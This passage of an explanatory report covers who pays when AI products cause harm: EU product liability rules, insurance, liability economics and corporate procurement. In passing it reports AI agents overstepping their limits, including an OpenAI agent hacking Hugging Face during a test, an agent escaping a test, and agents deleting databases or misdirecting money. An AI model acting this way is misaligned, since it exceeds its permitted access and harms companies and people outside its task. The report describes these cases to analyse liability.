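The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive under which it was unclear whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on the seller's servers. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer and is strictly liable for defects. A deployer that sells the system under its own brand counts as a manufacturer too. If a deployer builds a developer's defective model into its product, an injured person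 can claim the full loss from either company. When the developer is outside the EU, the person can also claim from the developer's importer or authorised representative.

The rules cover free products that a company supplies as part of its business, so they apply to the free version of a commercial chatbot. They do not cover open-source software that people develop or share outside any commercial activity.

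Only human beings can claim, but they need no contract with the manufacturer. A pedestrian whom a delivery robot hits has the same right as the robot's owner. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including psychological harm that doctors recognise;
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and excluding the defective product itself;
- loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work.

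Claimants can recover financial losses from such harm, such as lost wages or the cost of restoring files. They can also get money for pain and suffering if national law allows it. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is about safety, not usefulness, so a chatbot is not defective just because it is often wrong about football. A product is also not defective just because a rival product is better. But a warning does not make a dangerous product safe, and a security weakness can be a defect.

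This test should limit the effect of buyer tolerance. People who keep using chatbots despite knowing that they make mistakes can still be entitled to expect that a chatbot will not endanger them. The Georgia court's reasoning about OpenAI's warnings would matter less under the directive.

### Proving a defect

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove when the manufacturer holds the evidence. Suppose an AI heating controller leaves a boiler running and the house burns down. Once the owner has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the controller's logs. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the controller did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously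 malfunctioned in normal use. If a fire is the kind of damage that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the fire.

Even with the logs, the owner may be unable to explain what happened inside the model. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the owner only has to show that the controller was probably defective, or that a defect probably caused the fire. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

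A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be useful to AI developers, who often cannot predict what their models will do. But the directive's preamble seems to conflict with that use, because it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Courts will have to decide how the defence applies to such products. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will not allow the defence at all.

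Developers usually keep control of a model after they release it, so they remain liable for defects that later updates introduce. They are also liable for harm caused by their failure to supply a necessary security update. A developer owes no less because a hacker contributed to the harm, but may owe less if the victim's own carelessness did.

The directive forbids contract terms that limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and it bars national law from capping that liability. Anthropic's limit of six months' payments or $100 would therefore not apply if a defect in one of its products injured a European consumer. A deployer that compensates a victim can seek repayment from the developer under national law, but the contract between the two companies may limit how much it recovers. The developer's incentive to prevent the harm then depends partly on how well the deployer negotiated.

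It is unclear how the directive applies to harmful advice. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book is not strictly liable for its contents. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader whose skin reacted badly after she followed a printed health tip that gave the wrong treatment time. A chatbot developer will argue that giving the wrong dose of a medicine is the same kind of mistake, and the patient will answer that the software that produced the dose is defective.

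### Losses outside the directive

Businesses cannot claim under the directive, so neither PocketOS nor the rental firms could have used it, even if PocketOS had been a European company. Individuals can claim, but not for purely financial losses, such as a driver's taxi fare. This excludes much of the damage that AI products cause, including a penalty someone pays because a chatbot misread the tax rules, or $5,000 that someone's agent sends to the wrong account. According to ActuIA, companies that sell agents under their own brand will likewise be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

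The line is especially awkward for the self-employed. Suppose a photographer uses one laptop for work and for family pictures, and a defective AI product destroys the laptop and everything on it. The photographer can claim for the laptop, because property used partly for work still counts. The photographer can also claim for the family pictures, but not for clients' files or any other files used even partly for work. If a free backup exists, there may be no data loss to claim for.

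People and companies the directive doesn't cover can still rely on their contracts or on national laws about fault. French courts can award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness, whereas German law usually requires harm to a protected interest, such as health or property, unless the claimant can rely on a contract or a special statute. The publishers in Munich succeeded because German law also protects a company's reputation.

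Strict liability in the EU will give developers a reason to prevent injuries and the loss of personal files. What they pay for a business customer's losses will still depend mainly on their contracts.

### When the new rules take effect

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this date from 9 December in the original text.

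Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. An update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. In general, the change must alter what the product does in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and must create or increase a danger. A model released in November 2026 could therefore stay under the old rules through several routine updates.

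Many countries will miss the deadline. When Reed Smith checked in the summer of 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had draft laws, and seven had taken only early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry had produced a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

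The delay matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Someone harmed in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law must generally rely on the old law, although judges have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Januschewsky advises small Austrian software makers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

National laws may also differ more than the EU intended. Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording for when a claimant's difficulties justify a presumption, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

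### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered part of the gap. It would have helped people and companies who claimed under national laws about fault, including for financial losses where those laws allowed them. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Claimants would still have had to prove that a developer was at fault for breaking a relevant duty of care, but a court could then have presumed, under certain conditions, that this caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

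The parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a law that also covers testing and development. The product liability directive would normally not cover an agent that escapes during a test, because the developer has not yet put it on the market. The victim of the Hugging Face breach could not have claimed under the directive anyway, because it was a company.

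Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is sufficient to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who is also from the centre-right, was among those who had spoken about gaps in the law.

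Regulators can fine developers that break the AI Act, which may prevent some harms, but the Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The Munich court did not rely on the Act because it found that the Act only gives people a way to complain to a regulator, in addition to any other remedies they have.

### Security duties for software sellers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell connected devices and software to make them secure. Since 11 September 2026, a seller has had to report a security flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The seller must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for serious security incidents, but the final report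 is due within a month.

From December 2027, the Act's main duties will require sellers to design products securely, deal with flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act covers apps that customers install, but generally not services that run only on the seller's website, so it won't cover some AI products.

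Victims cannot claim compensation under the Act itself, but it can help them in court, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective under the liability directive.

### Who can recover for typical harms

The table assumes that the EU country concerned has adopted the directive and that the new rules cover the product.

| Harm | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
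| A firm loses money by relying on a wrong answer | The firm, under its contract and usually up to a cap | The firm, under its contract; nothing under the directive |
| An agent deletes a firm's database | The firm, under its contract; a tort claim is doubtful | The firm, under its contract; nothing under the directive |
| An agent deletes a person's family photos | The owner, usually up to the contract's cap | The owner, under the directive, without a cap |
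| An agent sends a consumer's money to the wrong account | The consumer, up to the contract's cap; a claim against the bank is uncertain | The consumer, under contract or payment law; nothing under the directive |
| A chatbot's design contributes to a user's injury or death | The user or family, if they prove a defect or carelessness; few courts have ruled | The user or family, under the directive, unless the court blames information alone |
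| A defective AI-controlled machine injures a stranger | The stranger, from the manufacturer | The stranger, under the directive |
| A stranger loses only money | Usually nobody | Nobody under the directive; national laws on fault vary |
| An AI product makes a false accusation | The victim, if they can prove defamation; Walters failed | The victim, under national law; the Munich publishers won an order but no damages |
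| An agent under test hacks another company | The hacked company, if it can prove fault or another legal wrong | The hacked company, under national law; nothing under the directive |

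## Would wider liability make AI products safer?

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its products cause would take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Economists call this deterrence. The accounting firm that uses AI for client letters will pay at most $2.50 per letter to halve the error rate. If the developer also had to compensate the other people its errors harm, halving the rate would save it another $10 per letter, so it could spend up to $12.50 per letter on the improvement. Buyers' tolerance of errors would then matter much less, because reducing errors would save the developer money even if it attracted no customers.

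In practice, companies rarely pay for all the harm, because victims have to notice it, trace it to the developer and win their case. If victims recover a fifth of their losses on average, liability adds $2 rather than $10 to what the developer will spend. The type of liability also determines who has to work out which precautions are worthwhile. Under strict liability the developer does, but if it is liable only for carelessness, a judge or jury does, and they may know little about training a language model.

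### Do markets and regulators make liability unnecessary?

The best-known case against relying on product liability is *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010). It argues that liability should get credit only for the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already achieve. For example, if buyers know that a $25 chainsaw guard prevents $100 of injuries, they will pay for the guard, and the manufacturer will fit it without any threat of a lawsuit.

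Buyers can severely punish companies whose products seem dangerous. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault. Regulators also require cars to meet crash standards and drugs to go through clinical trials.

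Polinsky and Shavell then looked at the three widely sold products that researchers had studied (small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine) and found no statistical evidence that liability had made them safer. Small-aircraft makers' liability and legal defence costs rose about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but researchers found no fall in the rate of fatal accidents that they could link to the increase. For every dollar that victims of product accidents received, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that liability to customers is often not worth its cost for widely sold products.

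Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that a handful of inconclusive studies cannot justify abolishing a body of law. Small aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products. Much of the technology that keeps a plane from crashing is also needed for it to fly at all, so its maker would work on safety even without liability. One of the studies that Polinsky and Shavell used concluded that liability had contributed to most of the car safety improvements it examined. In interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter published in 1983, executives of large firms said liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, but often didn't make clear what they should change.

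Goldberg and Zipursky also pointed out that markets react late. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. Like Sharkey, they argued that lawsuits expose such dangers. They added that markets and regulation might therefore work less well without lawsuits. They also thought that people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

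AI products only partly meet Polinsky and Shavell's conditions. They are widely sold, and journalists eagerly report their failures. But Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers react weakly to harm that is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace. A coding assistant, for example, may introduce a security flaw that no one exploits for years, by which time dozens of people have changed the program. AI is also less regulated than Polinsky and Shavell's main examples. The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for some AI systems, but the United States has no general equivalent of crash standards or drug trials for AI.

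As with aircraft, some safety work also makes the product more useful, so developers will work on accuracy even without liability. Isolating agents more strictly during tests doesn't benefit customers in this way. Polinsky and Shavell consider the case for liability stronger when victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers can't respond by buying less. Their scepticism about liability therefore applies much better to a chatbot's everyday mistakes than to OpenAI's agent hacking into Hugging Face.

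### Should the developer pay, or the expert who relied on its AI?

Many AI errors reach a victim through a professional who could have caught them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) modelled this situation in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Suppose a doctor is choosing between a safe treatment and an operation that benefits the doctor but may harm the patient. The doctor can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The system sometimes hallucinates, and its recommendation is then no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the recommendation, which exposes only some hallucinations.

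The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but the doctor cannot see whether it has, so the doctor pays a price based on the accuracy they expect. Whatever that price is, a developer that never has to compensate patients makes more profit by skipping the investment. The doctor foresees this and pays only for the basic technology. The developer can't prove its quality by charging more, because a careless rival could charge the same price, so in this model it invests only if it is liable.

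Putting liability on the doctor gives the best decisions about when to check and when to operate, because the doctor then bears the full cost of a mistake. If the developer pays whenever a doctor follows its system's advice, the doctor has less reason to check. A doctor with a reputation to protect may still check, but De Chiara and colleagues find that such a doctor sometimes checks more than is worthwhile or avoids the AI system altogether.

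They illustrate the trade-off with a graph. The values behind it can be read as follows: the operation is worth 4 to the doctor, and in 30% of cases it would do harm of 20 to the patient and cost the doctor 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. These values give the following results:

| AI's accuracy before any new investment | Doctor liable: final accuracy | Doctor liable: cases ending in harm | Developer liable: final accuracy | Developer liable: cases ending in harm |
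|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75%, with checking | 1.5% | 82%, no checking | 5.5% |
| 90% | 90%, with checking | 0.6% | 95%, no checking | 1.6% |
| 95% | 95%, no checking | 1.5% | 99%, no checking | 0.3% |

When the AI system is right 75% of the time, the doctor's checking protects patients far better than the developer's investment in safety does. When it is right 95% of the time, the doctor no longer finds checking worthwhile even when liable, so making the developer liable leads it to invest without reducing checking. The best liability rule can therefore change as the technology improves.

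With these values, total benefit is higher under developer liability once the basic technology is right about 83% of the time. At 90%, developer liability therefore produces more total benefit, but it also harms more than twice as many patients. The gain comes from saving the cost of checking and from carrying out successful operations that a check would have stopped. A liability rule can make an AI product more accurate and increase total benefit while still causing harm to more patients.

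One compromise is to make the developer pay for harm only if the doctor checked the AI's recommendation. This encourages checking, but doctors may then check low-risk recommendations just to make the developer liable, and courts need proof that the check took place.

In the model, only liability produces investment, but this result depends on doctors being unable to observe the system's accuracy. If they could observe it, making them liable would lead to the best investment as well as the best checking, because they would pay more for a better system. Public tests such as Artificial Analysis' already provide some information about accuracy. The model also assumes a single developer that never needs repeat business, so it leaves out reputation and competition, which might reward a careful company. It therefore supports developer liability most strongly for failures that tests and daily use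 do not reveal.

Contracts could undo the effect of making developers liable. De Chiara and colleagues assume that developers and deployers cannot reallocate liability between themselves, but OpenAI's standard business terms already pass many third-party claims on to deployers. Where such a clause applies, liability no longer gives the developer a reason to make its product safer. A law that aims to change developers' behaviour would have to limit such clauses.

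A developer can also accept liability voluntarily. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to defend customers against copyright claims may commit the company to preventing infringement, since it has agreed to pay if it doesn't.

### What liability did to research in other industries

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, manufacturers with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. Liability affected research into products more than research into production methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits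 over defective designs.

AI developers have so far paid little compensation for wrong answers, which would put them in the range where more liability means more research. But the study measured all research, not just safety research. AI developers already spend enormous sums on research, and how they divide the money matters more here than the total. Liability might shift some of it from developing new abilities to preventing failures without changing the total.

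In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a sudden increase in suppliers' liability risk. A maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, and patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Women with silicone breast implants also sued suppliers. Large chemical companies responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants. After these events, patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while patents for the materials themselves showed no significant change. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits.

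Developers that sell models to deployers are in a similar position to DuPont. If lawsuits over one medical chatbot threatened a developer's whole business, it might ban medical uses instead of making them safer. This risk is more than theoretical, because the *Garcia* ruling let a claim against Google as a component maker go ahead. But AI developers have more to lose by withdrawing than DuPont did, since professional uses matter a great deal to them and implants were a negligible market for DuPont. They can also do more to prevent harm, because they can retrain a model, restrict what it does and monitor its use, while DuPont had little control over the design of the implants. The comparison is closest for risky uses that bring in little money.

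*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017), an earlier study, found the opposite effect. When American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that helps prevent mistakes. Liability for deployers could create the same demand for reliable AI, even if developers paid nothing to victims.

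### How insurance could turn liability into safety requirements

A developer or deployer that faces large claims will usually try to insure against them. Insurance can make the policyholder less careful because the insurer now pays for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer then has a reason to prevent accidents, and it may understand them better than the policyholder does.

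Suppose a deployer wants $5 million of cover for an agent that works on its clients' databases. If the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of that size, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. If the agent has to ask before deleting anything, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected cost to $25,000. The insurer can cut the premium by up to $75,000 in return for this safeguard, or refuse cover without it. The discount saves the deployer money this year whether or not an accident would have happened, which may persuade a manager who would otherwise ignore a remote risk.

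*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives examples from other industries. American car insurers paid for crash tests long before the government ran its own, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Nuclear insurers inspect power stations. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer when monitored.

This works only if the insurer can tell a careful customer from a careless one, which takes data. With few past losses to study, the insurer might charge both deployers in the example the average of their expected costs, $62,500. The careful one would then gain nothing from its safeguard. AI also changes so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's. Insurers can instead model the causes of accidents, as they do for hurricanes, but this costs more than relying on past claims, and they mostly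 do it for very large risks.

Insurers also depend on their customers' accidents being largely independent. If 1,000 deployers each have $5 million of cover and a 2% annual chance of a total loss, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. But if they all use the same model, one faulty update could cause 1,000 claims at once and cost $5 billion. An insurer that fears this will cap its payments or exclude the risk, and then has less reason to work on preventing such failures.

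Competition may push insurers to offer better safety advice, but insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers. No insurer wants to pay for research that benefits its rivals just as much, so a market with few insurers may produce more of this research.

Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped customers keep damaging information secret after a breach. Trout, who wrote the paper on regulation by insurance, therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres. He sees the most potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and little in everyday product errors, which market forces already do much to limit. He proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one that developers own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial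 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, though he says the company did not fund the research.

### What insurers do now

Most business insurance was written without AI in mind. In late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as losses from hallucinations and copyright claims. When a policy is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. Insurers worry about this "silent AI" cover because they never charged for it, and they had the same problem with cyberattacks in the 2010s.

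More insurers have therefore begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Exclusions may increase demand for reliability, because a deployer that bears its own losses has more reason to choose a careful developer or limit what its agents can do. But they are bad for victims if the deployer is too small to pay. They also weaken the part of Polinsky and Shavell's argument that relies on victims having their own insurance, because a business harmed by an AI product it uses may find that its policy excludes the loss.

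Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for claims that result when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the product first, and the policy pays out if its performance later falls well below the test results. If a chatbot was wrong 5% of the time when tested and still is, the policy would not pay out, so this type of cover gives its developer little reason to reduce errors that buyers already accept.

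The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has written a safety standard for AI agents and links its insurance to an audit against that standard. An insurer that audits its customers stands to lose money if it passes a dangerous product, unlike a certifier that only collects a fee. But the insurer also wants to sell policies, and a strict audit turns customers away.

None of this applies to the largest risks. Standard insurance policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures, and they cap the payment for any single claim. Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and that insurers will not change this unless governments intervene.

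### Would liability stop useful products?

Companies pass much of the cost of liability on to buyers. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes people who buy a product in a competitive market as also buying an insurance policy bundled with it. The higher price will lead some people to stop buying, and sometimes that is the right decision. At a 5% error rate, each of the accounting firm's letters costs other people an average of $20. If the developer had to pay that and added it to the price, the firm would give up a product that does more harm than good.

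Legal costs can also make a firm give up a product whose benefits exceed its harms. At a 2% error rate, the firm saves $20 of work on each letter, pays $4 for checking and loses $2 to missed errors, while other people lose $8. The net benefit is $6 per letter. But if delivering $8 of compensation costs another $8 in legal fees, the price rises by $16, which is more than the firm's $14 gain, and the firm stops using the product. This example assumes that every victim claims, which is unlikely for small losses. Still, it shows why liability suits a few large harms better than many small ones, for which automatic refunds or penalties from a regulator may be cheaper.

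In 1986, Congress set up a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, partly because it feared that lawsuits would make vaccines scarce or too expensive. A similar fund could compensate people harmed by AI without a long trial, but it would encourage developers to make safer products only if those with worse safety records had to pay more into it.

### Would it favour large developers?

A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and insurance over millions of customers, while a new company may have to pay much of that cost before it has any customers. Wider liability could therefore leave buyers with fewer developers to choose from. That would weaken competition, which also gives developers a reason to improve.

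The best evidence on this comes from oil and gas. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Judson Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for producers to escape the cost of environmental damage by going bankrupt. Small producers cut production and their environmental record improved, while large producers hardly changed. The rule favoured large companies, partly because it removed an advantage that small ones had enjoyed at other people's expense. Wider liability may remove a similar advantage from small AI developers that release risky products and have few assets to lose. This is less true of a small developer whose products are safe but whose insurer cannot tell that they are.

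### Losses larger than the developer

A court cannot collect more than a developer has. Suppose an accident that would do $200 billion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Preventing it is worth $200 million a year to society, but a developer with $50 billion to lose would spend at most $50 million a year on prevention, because bankruptcy would cap its losses.

Insurance does not close this gap. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. Trout was less sure that OpenAI and Anthropic could, but his figures date from 2025 and both companies have grown a great deal since. Compulsory insurance would therefore improve small developers' incentives more than leading developers', although an insurer might still notice dangers that an overconfident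 founder had dismissed.

American nuclear law partly addresses this problem by making all operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, up to a limit. This gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others work. The law has required this sharing since 1975, yet the operators did not form an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Liability is a weak deterrent when an AI accident could bankrupt its developer, so safety would have to depend mostly on rules that require precautions beforehand.

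## Do large companies and governments demand reliability when they buy AI?

Large buyers, like legislatures, can require precautions before an accident happens. They can refuse to pay until the supplier meets their conditions, and they have lawyers and engineers to decide what those conditions should be.

### How a large company buys an AI product

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant that tells its staff what each customer's loan agreement allows. The purchase usually begins with a security questionnaire, which can have hundreds of questions and which the supplier fills in itself. The bank asks how the supplier encrypts data, which employees and outside companies can see it, and whether the supplier will train models on it. Few of the questions are about whether the assistant reads loan agreements correctly.

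The bank then asks for certificates. SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, such as who can log in to its systems. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period of months. Security is the only compulsory topic. A supplier can add "processing integrity", which includes accuracy, but the auditor judges it against the supplier's own commitments.

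ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company must assess the risks of its AI systems, make someone responsible for them and review its procedures, but it does not have to reach any particular error rate.

The bank can learn much more about accuracy from a trial on its own documents. If the assistant gets 25 of 500 questions wrong, its error rate on such questions is probably between 3% and 7%, and the bank can put the same questions to a rival product. But the bank can learn very little about rare failures from a trial of this size. An agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of causing one during a 500-task trial. The bank would need about 30,000 tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. The supplier may also replace the model a month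 after the trial, and the results may not apply to the new one.

The bank then negotiates the contract and can ask for more than the standard terms offer. Once the assistant is in use, the bank can keep checking a sample of its answers. This catches some of what the trial missed, but it uses staff time that the assistant was supposed to save.

### Why suppliers promise uptime and not correct answers

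Buyers and sellers can both measure uptime automatically and will nearly always agree on the result. But an assistant that answered every question wrongly could still meet a 99.9% uptime promise.

If a supplier promises accurate answers, it and the buyer must agree on what counts as an error, who decides, and how many answers to check. Suppose the supplier promises that no more than 3% of answers will be wrong and gives a refund in any month when a check finds more. Its true error rate is 2.5%, so it is keeping its promise. If reviewers check 200 answers a month, they will still find more than 3% wrong by chance in nearly one month in four. Checking 1,000 answers reduces this to about 13% of months, at five times the cost. The error rate will also rise if the buyer's staff start asking harder questions, and the supplier cannot control what they ask.

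Some suppliers charge for results instead. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each customer query that its AI agent resolved. It counted a query as resolved if the customer said so, or left without asking for more help. This pricing gives the supplier a reason to make the agent useful, but the supplier also gets paid when a customer believes a wrong answer and leaves.

### Do certificates identify the better suppliers?

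A certificate is informative only if careful companies are more likely to hold it than careless ones. Suppose 60% of AI suppliers are careful, and 90% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones have a certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate should put the chance that the supplier is careful at 63%, barely above the original 60%. If only 20% of the careless suppliers had the certificate, the chance would be 87%.

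A certificate can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. Edelman compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with software. The software gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs on offer to check them for spyware.

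In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites and reported that 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained after he controlled for the sites' popularity and, roughly, their type.

Economists call it adverse selection when the offer of a certificate mainly attracts the companies that deserve it least. An untrustworthy site has a lot to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. The sites paid its fees, so stricter standards would have cost it money. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without concluding that any required a member to change its practices. Edelman suggests the certificates survived because some users trusted them naively or were slow to learn.

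TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that about 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. A site can make the required changes and still be worse than average, so this doesn't refute Edelman's comparison. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending customers hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did identify better sites, though its value was limited.

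AI certificates avoid some of these problems. A SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests and the failures they found, so an expert buyer can learn more from it than from a logo. The auditor can also lose its professional licence. But suppliers still choose and pay their auditors, and largely decide which systems the audit covers. The biggest problem may be that if large customers insist on a certificate, nearly every serious supplier will get one, and it will no longer help buyers choose between them. Nobody appears to have repeated Edelman's test by comparing the failures of certified and uncertified AI suppliers.

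ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 could therefore work quite well as minimum standards for management and security, but the bank couldn't use them to determine which assistant makes fewer mistakes. To certify accuracy, an auditor would have to test the model itself, as some insurers already do, and test it again when the developer changed it.

### What corporate buyers rank highest, and when they walk away

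Corporate buyers say in surveys that they care about quality. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers the same year and found that companies changed models for better performance more than for lower prices. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the field in late 2025. About a third named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into use, making it the most common answer.

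All three sponsors profit when companies spend more on AI, and "performance" can mean handling harder tasks as well as making fewer errors. The most useful figures describe what buyers did. In Menlo's survey, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, while only 11% had switched suppliers. Buyers evidently want better models, but a developer has less to fear from a bad release if it expects customers to wait for the next one.

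Some buyers drop AI products after trying them. In June 2024, McDonald's told its franchisees that it was ending a trial of IBM's automated drive-through ordering at more than 100 restaurants. Two years earlier, an investment analyst had put the system's accuracy in the low 80% range, below the 95% or so it needed for a national launch. McDonald's did not publicly blame errors, and it said it still expected to use voice ordering in future. It could judge the system's reliability more easily than most buyers of AI can, because customers notice a wrong order within minutes.

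A buyer can also recover money from a company that uses AI in its work. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model in preparing the report, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The government had paid for advice it expected to be accurate, and Deloitte had a reputation to protect. The refund gave Deloitte a reason to check its work, but it cost OpenAI nothing directly.

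### JPMorgan's letter to its software suppliers

In April 2025, Patrick Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, wrote in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* that fierce competition had led software suppliers to put new features ahead of security and rush out products without adequate protection. Over the previous three years, security incidents at several suppliers had forced the bank to act quickly, including by cutting some of them off.

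Opet's main technical complaint was about software that runs on the supplier's computers and connects directly to a customer's internal systems. Companies used to keep outside connections separate from their most sensitive data. Now an attacker can get through with a single stolen access token. His example was an AI service that reads employees' email to organise their calendars. It saves time when it works properly, but anyone who breaks into it can also read the email.

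He asked suppliers to treat security as at least as important as new products, and to show continuously that their protections work instead of relying on annual compliance checks. He also urged other customers to reject these connections until suppliers offer something better.

The letter appeared at the start of the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity event. According to SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve*, it expressed a frustration many security leaders shared. People were still discussing it in August, when *Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) described its effect on the industry.

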